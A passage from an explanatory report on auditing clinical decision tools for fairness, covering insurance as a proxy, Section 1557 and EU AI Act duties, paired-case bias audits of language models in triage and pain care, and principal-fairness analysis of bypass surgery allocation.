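| Disabled, on Medicaid | 200 | 200 |
| Poor but not disabled, on Medicaid | 80 | 320 |
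| Offered home nursing, all patients | 20% | 20% |
| Offered home nursing, Medicaid patients | 71% | 38% |

Race has no effect on whether the hospital offers a patient a nurse. But among Medicaid patients, the hospital offers one to 71% of white patients and 38% of Black patients, because more of the white patients qualified for Medicaid through disability. An auditor who compared only patients with the same insurance would wrongly conclude that the hospital discriminates by race. Adjusting for disability as well would remove the error, but only if the records show who is disabled. The unadjusted figure avoids this error, so an auditor should report it even when the adjusted one seems closer to the question.

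### Error rates by insurance type

*Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019) is an early audit by insurance type, which served as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Its models used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths in intensive care and psychiatric readmissions within 30 days. The predictions of intensive care deaths had higher error rates for women than for men, and for publicly insured than for privately insured patients. Error rates for psychiatric readmission also varied by insurance type.

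This finding helped put insurance on the list of attributes that auditors check, but it is weak evidence of unfairness to poor people. Public insurance includes Medicare, and older patients die more often in intensive care. Suppose, for illustration, that 14% of publicly insured patients and 6% of privately insured patients die. A model that predicts survival for everyone would have those same error rates. A difference in overall error rates may therefore reflect only how common the outcome is in each group.

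Newer results are mixed. In the emergency department study by Wang and colleagues, the model missed fewer of the long waits among uninsured than insured patients. Outcomes and populations differ too much across studies to say that models have improved for the uninsured.

### When should coverage affect a decision?

An auditor can usually start by assuming that a direct effect of race on a medical decision is wrong, but whether a direct effect of insurance is wrong depends on the decision. For example, a doctor might be choosing between two blood pressure drugs (the figures are again invented). Drug A works for 80% of the people who take it and drug B for 60%. Among insured patients, 90% can afford either drug. Among uninsured patients, 30% can afford drug A and 90% can afford drug B.

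| Share of patients whose blood pressure improves | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | 72% | 54% |
| Uninsured | 24% | 54% |

A doctor who prescribes drug A to insured patients and drug B to uninsured ones fails the single-field test and counterfactual fairness, yet each group gets the better of its two options. Prescribing drug A to everyone would make the uninsured much worse off. The remaining gap, 72% against 54%, comes from the price of drug A, and an auditor should report it as a problem for the health system to solve. Finding the uninsured a discount on drug A would help them more than making the prescriptions match.

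Triage is different because how long a patient can safely wait depends on the illness. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires nearly all US emergency departments to screen anyone who comes in and forbids them to delay screening to ask about insurance. A nurse can measure severity directly, so there is little reason to move uninsured patients up the queue on the grounds that they may have put off care and arrived sicker. A model trained on past decisions might also learn to do the opposite, making uninsured patients wait longer or giving them less care.

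Many decisions fall between these two. A referral is no use if the specialist doesn't take the patient's plan, but a doctor who withholds the referral for that reason leaves no record that the patient needed a specialist. It would be better to separate the medical judgment from the arrangements, so that an auditor can require the judgment "needs a cardiologist" to be the same whatever the coverage, and allow the choice of cardiologist to vary.

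### What Section 1557 requires

eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's continuously updated online version of the rule that implements Section 1557, bans discrimination on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It applies to health programs that receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes most hospitals. It also applies to many insurers, but it protects their customers from discrimination by race or sex, for example, and not from discrimination for being uninsured.

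One part of the rule, § 92.210, deals with "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes any tool, automated or not, that a hospital or other covered organization uses to support clinical decisions. The organization has three duties:

1. It must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
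3. For each one it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

In 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained how it would interpret these duties. The rule covers flowcharts, formulas and AI, including tools that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It doesn't cover billing or scheduling tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions. To judge whether an organization made reasonable efforts to identify tools, the office may consider the organization's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed and whether the organization has a process for evaluating tools. The office did not prescribe a specific way to reduce the risk. For example, a hospital could replace a kidney function formula that adjusts for race with the newer one that doesn't.

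Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, insurance status matters only as a proxy for a protected attribute. The HHS Office for Civil Rights states that the section prohibits discrimination by proxy, so a hospital could break the law by using Medicaid status to screen out Black patients or Medicare status to screen out older ones. But the office does not require organizations to identify every tool whose inputs indirectly measure a protected attribute, because there are too many such tools. It asks them only to be careful with tools known to use such inputs.

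The second duty leaves a large gap. A hospital has to identify its use of the PREVENT equations because they take account of age and sex, although the office expects that using age will often have a sound clinical purpose. The hypothetical care program that refers patients with at least five clinic visits has no such input, so the duty wouldn't lead anyone to examine it, even though its effect on patients with poor access to clinics is much harder to defend. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the program.

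### Federal policy in late 2026

The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on May 1, 2025. Shortly before, the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities, a reorganization of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made it less clear whether the department would enforce the duties.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left section 92.210 in place. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the department will not enforce those parts and that the rest of the rule remains in force. The rule therefore still covers sex, the attribute an auditor examines when comparing men with women, but HHS no longer treats unequal care for transgender patients as a violation based on gender identity.

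A larger change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. In July 2026, HHS ended liability under its Title VI rules for disparate impact, which requires no intent to discriminate. The Department of Justice (2025) had already cut back its own Title VI rules. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Now that federal enforcement has ended too, they have effectively no recourse for disparate impact under that law.

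LeadingAge also notes that the change applies only to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination and part of its enforcement procedure from Title VI, so HHS or a court could read it just as narrowly. It is therefore open to dispute whether a hospital can still violate Section 1557 through an unintended racial disparity.

### Would a counterfactual audit meet the duty?

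An audit alone would not meet these duties, because the second calls for an inventory of tools and the third requires the organization to act on what it finds. An audit would still help show reasonable efforts, since the Office for Civil Rights considers whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. A single-field test could also show that a tool responds to race when the developer hasn't said how it works. The office doesn't require hospitals to obtain a developer's training data, but it expects them to ask about inputs or consult public sources when they have reason to suspect a problem. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) offers model contract clauses for demanding more from vendors and argues that the health system leaders who buy these tools have the most direct leverage over them.

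The type of audit matters more now that HHS focuses on intent. If a tool's recommendation changes when only the race field changes, the hospital is using race and would have to justify that. But a violation of counterfactual fairness may come entirely from unequal access to clinics, as in the care program. Such a violation resembles disparate impact, the theory HHS has abandoned under Title VI.

The remedy could also cause legal trouble. One way to make the care program counterfactually fair was to require five visits from one group and three from the other. If the groups are racial, the hospital would be deciding by race. According to LeadingAge, the provisions HHS removed in July included one that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. In September, HHS (2026) announced that Duke's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its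 admissions. A hospital would face less legal risk if it replaced the visit count with a better measure of need, which would also help patients of any race who can't get to a clinic.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk, along with AI that triages emergency patients or prices health insurance. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent it. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find these biases. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

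The Act doesn't name insurance status either, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include property and social origin, which are closer to insurance status than anything in Section 1557. A patient without coverage might therefore have a more direct argument in Europe, although far fewer people there are uninsured. Like the US rule, the Act doesn't prescribe a counterfactual test, so developers can look for bias with either group or causal measures.

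## What have paired-case audits of language models found?

Language models often change their medical advice when an auditor changes only the patient's stated race, gender or income. But in recent audits that measured the size of the effect, the average differences by race were small, and the models tended to recommend slightly more care for Black patients. Paired-case audits are simple to run on software but easy to misread, because a model may change its answer when it gets the same case twice, and the difference between two models' answers about a patient can be far larger than the difference either model shows between Black and white patients.

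### From job applications to software

The paired-case design comes from studies of people. In the résumé experiment described earlier, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), résumés randomly assigned white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those assigned Black-sounding names. Schulman and colleagues (1999) had already run a similar study with 720 doctors, who watched recorded interviews with actors playing patients with chest pain and said whether they would refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, a test for blocked heart arteries. The doctors referred Black women less often than white men.

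Each doctor saw only one patient, because anyone who heard the same story twice would guess the study's purpose. The researchers therefore had to compare different doctors. A language model has no record of earlier requests unless the auditor supplies one, so the same model can answer two versions of a case that differ only in the attribute being tested. These audits also cost very little. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) analyzed 58,080 answers and paid commercial services $14.68 for those they could not generate on their own computer.

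Auditors can't rerun a nurse's past decision with the patient's gender changed. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) instead trains a language model to copy nurses' triage decisions, then tests the model on pairs of cases that differ in gender. The result applies to the nurses only if the model copies their decisions accurately.

A paired-case audit, like any test that changes a single field, measures only the response to a label. It leaves out indirect effects, such as diagnoses missing from a record because the patient was uninsured.

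### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They presented each case in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds and asked about triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, collecting more than 1.7 million answers. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* lists race, gender, sexuality, income and housing among the details they changed, but not insurance, for which income is the nearest substitute.

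The models more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled high-income than for others. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. It also reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for multiple comparisons.

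The consistency across models makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean the effects are large. With 1.7 million answers, a difference too small to matter to any patient can be statistically significant. Ratios can also mislead when the baseline rate is missing. A sevenfold increase from 1% adds 6 assessments per 100 patients, while the same increase from 10% adds 60.

The imaging result is the most worrying for an audit of insurance because it resembles the expected gap between patients who can and can't pay, though it doesn't show which group got the right number of scans. According to UCSF, adding instructions to the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

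### Pain: small gaps between patients, large gaps between models

Pain is a useful subject for an audit because no laboratory test measures it, so a doctor has to interpret what the patient reports. An audit can also test for disparities already found among human doctors. US studies have repeatedly found that Black and Hispanic patients get less pain treatment than white patients. In one emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores got an opioid.

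Q-Pain (2021) introduced a set of written pain cases and found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. Cameron Young and colleagues (2025) gave 40 real cases to GPT-4 and Gemini, presenting each case with every combination of race and sex, and found that neither race nor sex affected pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

Young and Matthews extended this work to 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in model and in settings such as whether the model reasons at length before answering. The models included open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, as well as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last three are small and inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the strongest models available in late 2026.

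Each case described one of eight patients, covering every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment, and the auditors compared the answers for the other seven patients with those for the white man. All 24 model configurations answered six cases that the auditors drafted with a language model, and 17 also answered 50 Q-Pain cases written by a clinician.

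In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the others repeated it in 83% and 61% of answers. An audit that used these cases would have found no bias, but only because the models were copying the rating. Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing the room or guarding an injured leg.

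In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction across all of them. The largest average difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and in 237 of 238 comparisons the data were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction that treated each configuration separately. In all six, a Black patient received a higher pain rating, or an opioid more often, than the white man.

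The evidence on opioids is less conclusive. An initial study of four models on the six drafted cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The 50 Q-Pain cases allowed 238 comparisons of how often a model offered an opioid. The data ruled out a gap of more than 10 points in 229 of these comparisons, but a gap of more than 5 points in only 170. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly have been offered one more often. The clinician's recommended answer was a low dose of an opioid in every case, so the audit can't show whether a model withholds opioids from patients who shouldn't have them.

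Differences between models were much larger. Given the same cases about a white man, Google's Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Meta's small Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. Settings also affected the answers. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain nearly 0.4 points higher and offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. A version of Gemma 3 on a commercial service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the auditors' computer, although the serving software and prompt template also differed. Because results can vary with configuration, a hospital would need to audit the same configuration it installs.

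### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, in the hope that discussion will correct individual errors. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also removes differences by race. The test used the Emergency Severity Index, a US triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and 120 cases from real emergency department records.

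Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first answered independently, then revised their answers in two rounds of debate, and a final step combined the results. The researchers tested 20 settings, pairing each of five models with four ways of organizing the debate, which differed in whose answers each copy could read.

Changing "White" to "Black" altered the initial triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. The table shows how many of each model's 1,440 readings changed in each direction.

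| Model | Triage level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

The changes partly cancel out. Qwen3's answers changed 80 times in one direction and 25 in the other, a net of 55 out of 1,440, or about 0.04 of a triage level on average if each change was a single level. After the debate, the team's final answer was more urgent for the Black version in all 20 settings, but by an average of less than 0.07 of a level in each. The models' own initial answers differed from the level in the hospital record by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so for most patients a model's general inaccuracy is a much bigger problem than its response to race.

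The agreement across 20 settings is also weaker evidence than 20 independent repetitions would be. All the teams rated the same 120 cases, and the four teams built from each model started with the same tendencies, so the result is closer to five repetitions.

Neither telling the final step to be fair nor removing every mention of race from its input changed the average gap by more than about 0.02 of a level. By then, the copies had already turned race into ordinary triage numbers. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 settings. In a further test, Wang and colleagues examined 1,983 written explanations from pairs of runs that ended with different triage levels. None mentioned race, so reading them would not have helped an auditor.

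Removing race from the case given to every copy prevented the label from having an effect and left accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different racial version of the patient. When all the copies could read one another's answers, this reduced the gap between copies given a Black patient and those given a white one by 67% to 94%. In a chain, where each copy read only the previous one's answer, it widened the gap for three of the five models. Leaving race out is simpler wherever race has no medical use, although other details in a record may still indicate it.

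The researchers also argue that debate can create a sex bias that disappears before the final answer. The evidence is thin and rests on ten cases in which one type of team changed its imaging decisions during the debate, each time in favor of the male version.

### Added phrases and insurance

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of insurance status. The researchers gave ten open models 352 real cases of children in an emergency department and recorded each model's triage level. Then they added one line of context, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and asked the models again. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore insurance, race and other nonclinical details.

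The audit compares an added phrase with no phrase, so it cannot separate the effect of the phrase's meaning from the effect of adding any text. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, adding that a child was Black changed the triage level in 67 of the 352 cases, and adding "White" changed it in 56. Both additions moved more children to a less urgent level than to a more urgent one, by a margin of seven for "Black" and six for "White". The extra line evidently changed the model's answers, but the race it named made little difference to the overall result.

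The same check gives a different result for insurance. The table includes a second version of the model, which the team trained further on about 117,000 nurse-rated triage cases.

| Model and added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, commercial insurance | 65 | 5 | 60 less urgent |
| Original, uninsured | 51 | 18 | 33 less urgent |
| Further trained, commercial insurance | 27 | 3 | 24 less urgent |
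| Further trained, uninsured | 14 | 6 | 8 less urgent |

Both phrases made the models treat children as less urgent, but commercial insurance had the larger effect. The models therefore treated uninsured children as more urgent than commercially insured ones, by a net 27 cases in the original model and 16 in the further-trained one. An auditor who looked only at the "uninsured" rows would conclude that the models discriminate against uninsured children. In the original model, the two phrases changed almost the same number of answers (70 and 69), so an auditor who only counted changes would conclude that insurance status makes no difference.

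Aljohani and colleagues also repeated the same cases five times with randomness turned off, and dropped one model that gave the same answer all five times in only 4% of cases. They then added symptoms that should change the triage level. When the added line reported that a child was having a seizure, the further-trained model moved every case to a more urgent level, so added text could still change its answers. Across all the phrases about patients' backgrounds and circumstances, the further-trained model changed its answer in 5.3% of cases, against 16.0% for the original model and 41% for one of Google's larger medical models. Its decisions could still be unfair, because if nurses rated some children as less urgent than they should have, the model may have learned to do the same even without a label in the text.

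Other audits have the same difficulty with added text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. If a question didn't begin with an age, their program inserted an age of 45, even when the question was about a newborn. Some answers may therefore have changed because the age was wrong or the case was garbled.

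Auditors can solve this by giving every version of a case a phrase of the same form. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* does this in an audit of Chinese models, describing every patient as either having or lacking health insurance, in all combinations with sex, ethnicity, education and income. An auditor could also add a line that should not affect the answer, such as how the hospital sends appointment reminders, and measure how many answers change.

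### How often does a model disagree with itself?

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same case can get different answers. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when an auditor submits the same input again.

Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a man with a broken leg in 80% of runs. Two independent runs of this same case will give different answers 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If gender has no effect on the model's recommendations, changing "man" to "woman" will also change the answer in 32% of pairs. An auditor who hadn't measured this noise floor might report that gender affects about a third of the model's decisions.

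Now suppose that gender does matter, and the model recommends an opioid in 80% of runs for the man but only 70% for the woman. Only the man gets an opioid in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of pairs, and only the woman does in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, so the answer changes in 38% of pairs. The noise floor is 32% for the man's case and 42% for the woman's, an average of 37%. The woman's chance of getting an opioid is 10 points lower, but the share of changed answers is only one point above the average noise floor.

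This holds generally. If p and q are the two patients' chances of a yes, and the runs are independent, then

share changed − average noise floor = (p − q)²

A difference of 10 points adds one point to the share of changed answers, and a difference of 3 points adds less than a tenth of a point. A rate close to the noise floor is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair. Comparing the two directions of change, 24% against 14% in this example, is a better test because noise alone would change answers equally often in each direction.

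Real noise floors vary a lot. *Instability floors* (Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that one clinical system changed its action in 2.2% of repeated pairs when deciding whether to escalate to intensive care, and in 17.9% when deciding whether to be cautious with a controlled drug. In an earlier triage audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five proprietary models. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers when a case is repeated unchanged.

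In their pain audit, Young and Matthews measured how often decisions changed when the same case was repeated. With race and sex stated, Gemma 3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of repeated pairs, and in 19.3% when the patient's identity also changed. Across the larger study, changing the identity typically raised the share of changed answers by half a percentage point. By the formula above, a difference of about 7 points in opioid rates between identities would produce the same increase, so this comparison can't rule out a moderate bias. Young and Matthews's direct estimates of the average differences are stronger evidence.

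Noise can't easily explain the one-sided results in the team audit. Llama moved the Black version to a more urgent level 99 times and the white version 11 times. Some of the 110 changes were probably random, but random changes would have split about evenly.

### Labels, names and wording

An auditor can state a patient's race ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or imply it with a name such as Lakisha Washington. Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, so an explicit label may make a model more cautious than a name would. In the pain audit, the tendency to rate Black patients' pain slightly higher appeared in 15 of 17 configurations with explicit labels and in 12 with names. None of the six differences that remained significant after correction within a configuration came from the name versions.

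Names can confound an audit because they also suggest a person's age, class and region. In the initial pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Because the auditors had used two names for each group, they could trace most of the pattern to one name, Greg Baker. The model gave him an average rating of 7.67 and gave the other white man, Todd Walsh, 7.77. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the auditors could easily have reported a racial difference. The gap between the two men is small enough to be chance, which is another reason to use many names.

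A much larger experiment supports this caution. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different demographic cues yield inconsistent conclusions about LLM personalization and bias*, sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change the size and direction of the apparent bias. Real records contain many other cues, such as an address or a way of speaking. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tests 32 such details, each in a favorable and an unfavorable wording, and finds that they affect triage. Some of these details may be medically relevant, so a change in the answer isn't necessarily a response to race or class.

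The form of the question also affects the results. *The audit decides the verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name, and found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. Asking the model to rank people instead of rating them had effects about as large as the differences between groups. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that whether race and sex significantly affected triage depended on the model and the prompt style.

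Most of these audits also test a model's short answer to a single message. A bias might appear only in a longer exchange, for example if a model asks some patients fewer follow-up questions. Omar's team plans to simulate conversations with several steps, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

### How many comparisons, and how strict a test?

An auditor who tests many models, groups and outcomes will find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,386 comparisons with no real effects would produce up to about 69 false alarms on average. Young and Matthews found 25 differences with p-values below the threshold before correction. Gemma 3's higher pain rating for women with Hispanic names had a p-value of 0.015, which would have looked convincing by itself, but it rose to 0.103 after correction for the seven groups compared with white men. This was also one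 of the results that depended on Greg Baker.

Strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. The six differences favoring Black patients remained statistically significant when the auditors corrected for seven comparisons at a time, but not when they corrected for all 1,386. Either correction can be appropriate, depending on the question. A hospital about to install one model has good reason to look at that model's seven comparisons, while someone asking whether language models in general are biased should consider all of them. In both cases, the range of differences that the data can't exclude is more useful than a count of significant results.

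The pain audit found nothing significant across the whole study, while the team audit found a gap in every setting. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the standards they applied. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and relied on the consistent direction of the gaps. The pain audit's results also favored Black patients in most configurations, typically by a few hundredths of a point on a ten-point scale. Omar and colleagues likewise found that models directed Black patients to urgent care more often. Most plausibly, an explicit "Black" label often nudges these models toward slightly more care, the opposite of the usual pattern among human doctors. Young and Matthews suggest that safety training may be responsible, though they did not test this.

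### Is more urgent care a benefit or an error?

Wang and colleagues count the tendency to favor Black patients as a harm, even though more urgent triage could help a patient who would otherwise have waited. An emergency department has limited staff, so moving one patient forward makes others wait, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry their own risks. The researchers also object on principle to care that depends on a patient's identity rather than need.

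The principle is sound, but whether patients are worse off depends on whether the original triage level was right. In the team audit, the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. For four of the five models, the rating for the Black version was slightly closer to the hospital's, because the shift toward urgency partly offset this tendency. The hospital's ratings may also be wrong. If its nurses underestimated how urgently Black patients needed care, a model that rated them as more urgent could be closer to what they needed.

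It is even less clear whether other decisions help or harm the patient. An extra opioid prescription can relieve pain or lead to dependence, and an unnecessary mental health assessment may delay the treatment the patient came for.

An auditor can address this by checking the changes against what later happened to the patients, as Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) did in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. Young and Matthews report that homelessness, substance use, psychiatric history, frequent visits and age produced harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance status did not. A hospital that tests its triage software only for race, gender and insurance could therefore miss the labels most likely to put a patient at risk.

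## Are patients who would benefit equally treated equally?

Whether a difference in treatment harms anyone depends on what the treatment would have done for each patient. Criteria built on treatment counterfactuals therefore compare patients who would have had the same outcomes rather than patients with similar records. The main clinical example, an audit of heart procedures at a New York hospital, found that among patients who would have benefited from bypass surgery, women were less likely than men to get it, and Black patients were less likely than others. But the audit relies on an assumption that no data can test and on heart attack rates that are too high to be believable.

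### Patients saved by treatment look low-risk

Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black patients would each have a heart attack without a drug that always prevents one. Doctors gave it to 70 of the white patients and 40 of the Black patients. The records contain 30 heart attacks among the white patients and 60 among the Black patients, although both groups needed the drug equally. A model trained on these records would predict half as much risk for white patients as for Black patients. A model that correctly flagged all 200 patients would seem to have raised 70 false alarms among white patients and 40 among Black patients.

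*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem using more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate a family, and the models predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. An ordinary model learned from every call, while a counterfactual model learned only from calls that staff had not investigated, so it estimated the risk of another report if no one investigated.

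The team then looked at the most serious cases, in which the agency later placed a child outside the home. If the agency investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, the ordinary model would miss nearly half of these cases, while the counterfactual model would catch 73%. The ordinary model underestimated the risk in families that past investigations had helped. A weakness of the counterfactual model is that it assumes the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later risk.

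Correcting a model for fairness can make it less fair if the correction uses recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues generated artificial data in which two groups had the same risk without treatment, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received a treatment that cut the risk by 90%. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the model's average predicted risk was 50% in both groups. They then used a standard method to equalize the error rates measured against recorded outcomes. Afterward, the average prediction for these people was 42% in the more-treated group and 36% in the other, so the less-treated group appeared to need treatment less.

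### Counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness

Coston and colleagues propose judging a model against Y(0), the outcome a person would have without treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds requires that people with the same Y(0) have the same chance of selection in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This criterion hypothetically changes only the patient's treatment, whereas the similarly named criterion in the Stanford study described earlier changes the patient's group.

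Two patients with the same Y(0) can still differ in whether treatment would help them. Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore use both potential outcomes. Principal fairness requires that people who would respond in the same way to each option have the same chance of treatment:

P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁, A = b)

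With two treatment options and a yes-or-no outcome, patients fall into four response groups. For example, patients with narrowed heart arteries can have bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around the blockage, or a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. The outcome is whether they have a heart attack within a year. In the invented hospital below, 100 women and 100 men respond to the two procedures in the same way.

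| Response group | Heart attack with stent | Heart attack with surgery | Patients of each sex | Women who get surgery | Men who get surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | no | no | 50 | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Only surgery works | yes | no | 20 | 4 (20%) | 14 (70%) |
| Only a stent works | no | yes | 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| Neither works | yes | yes | 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) |
| Total | | | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |

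The hospital operates on 30% of women and 30% of men, so it satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, because 40 patients of each sex would have a heart attack with a stent, and 18 of the 40 in each group get surgery. But among patients for whom only surgery would prevent a heart attack, 70% of men and 20% of women get surgery. As a result, 38 women and 28 men have heart attacks.

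Surgeons are operating on the wrong women, but an auditor reading the records would probably conclude that surgery itself is riskier for women, because 16 of 30 women have a heart attack after surgery, compared with 6 of 30 men.

The two criteria can also disagree in the other direction. Imai and Jiang give an example in which a judge is equally likely to detain defendants who would respond alike to detention, whatever their group. Yet among all defendants who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66% of Group A and 62% of Group B. The rates differ because a larger share of these defendants in Group A would offend even if detained, and the judge detains such people more often.

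*Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) uses only two groups, people who would benefit from treatment and everyone else. Those groups would be enough to find the problem in the table, but the second would combine patients whom surgery would harm with patients for whom it would make no difference.

Principal fairness compares groups of patients, so it can't establish that a hospital treated one particular woman unfairly. The verdict also depends on the outcome, so a hospital might be fair with respect to heart attacks but unfair with respect to strokes. And since doctors can't see which response group a patient belongs to when they choose a treatment, a violation doesn't show that any of them acted badly.

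### The Columbia audit

*Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2022) applied principal fairness to 21,213 patients with coronary artery disease at Columbia University's medical center. Of these patients, 6,077 (28.6%) had bypass surgery, and the rest had stents or similar treatment through a catheter. The outcome was a heart attack within a year. About a third of the patients were women, and 15.6% were Black.

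The team fitted three models to the patients' diagnoses, prescriptions, demographic details, insurance and neighborhood deprivation:

1. The risk of a heart attack with surgery, estimated from patients who had surgery.
2. The risk of a heart attack with a stent, estimated from patients who had one.
3. The probability of getting surgery, estimated from everyone.

Suppose the models predict that a patient has a 60% risk with a stent and a 20% risk with surgery. The team multiplies the probabilities as if the two outcomes were independent. The chance that only surgery works is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. There is a 32% chance that both work, a 12% chance that neither works and an 8% chance that only a stent works. The patient therefore counts partly toward all four response groups.

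Let e(xᵢ) be patient i's estimated probability of surgery and wᵣ(xᵢ) their estimated probability of belonging to response group r. For patients with attribute a, the surgery rate in that response group is a weighted average:

P(D = 1 | r, A = a) = Σᵢ e(xᵢ) · wᵣ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵣ(xᵢ)

The table gives the estimated surgery rates. The gaps are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Response group | Women / men | Gap | Black / other patients | Gap |
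|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 25.2% / 29.6% | −4.4 (−6.7 to −2.1) | 23.5% / 28.9% | −5.4 (−9.3 to −1.6) |
| Only surgery works | 16.8% / 24.5% | −7.7 (−11.2 to −4.2) | 15.4% / 22.7% | −7.2 (−10.2 to −4.3) |
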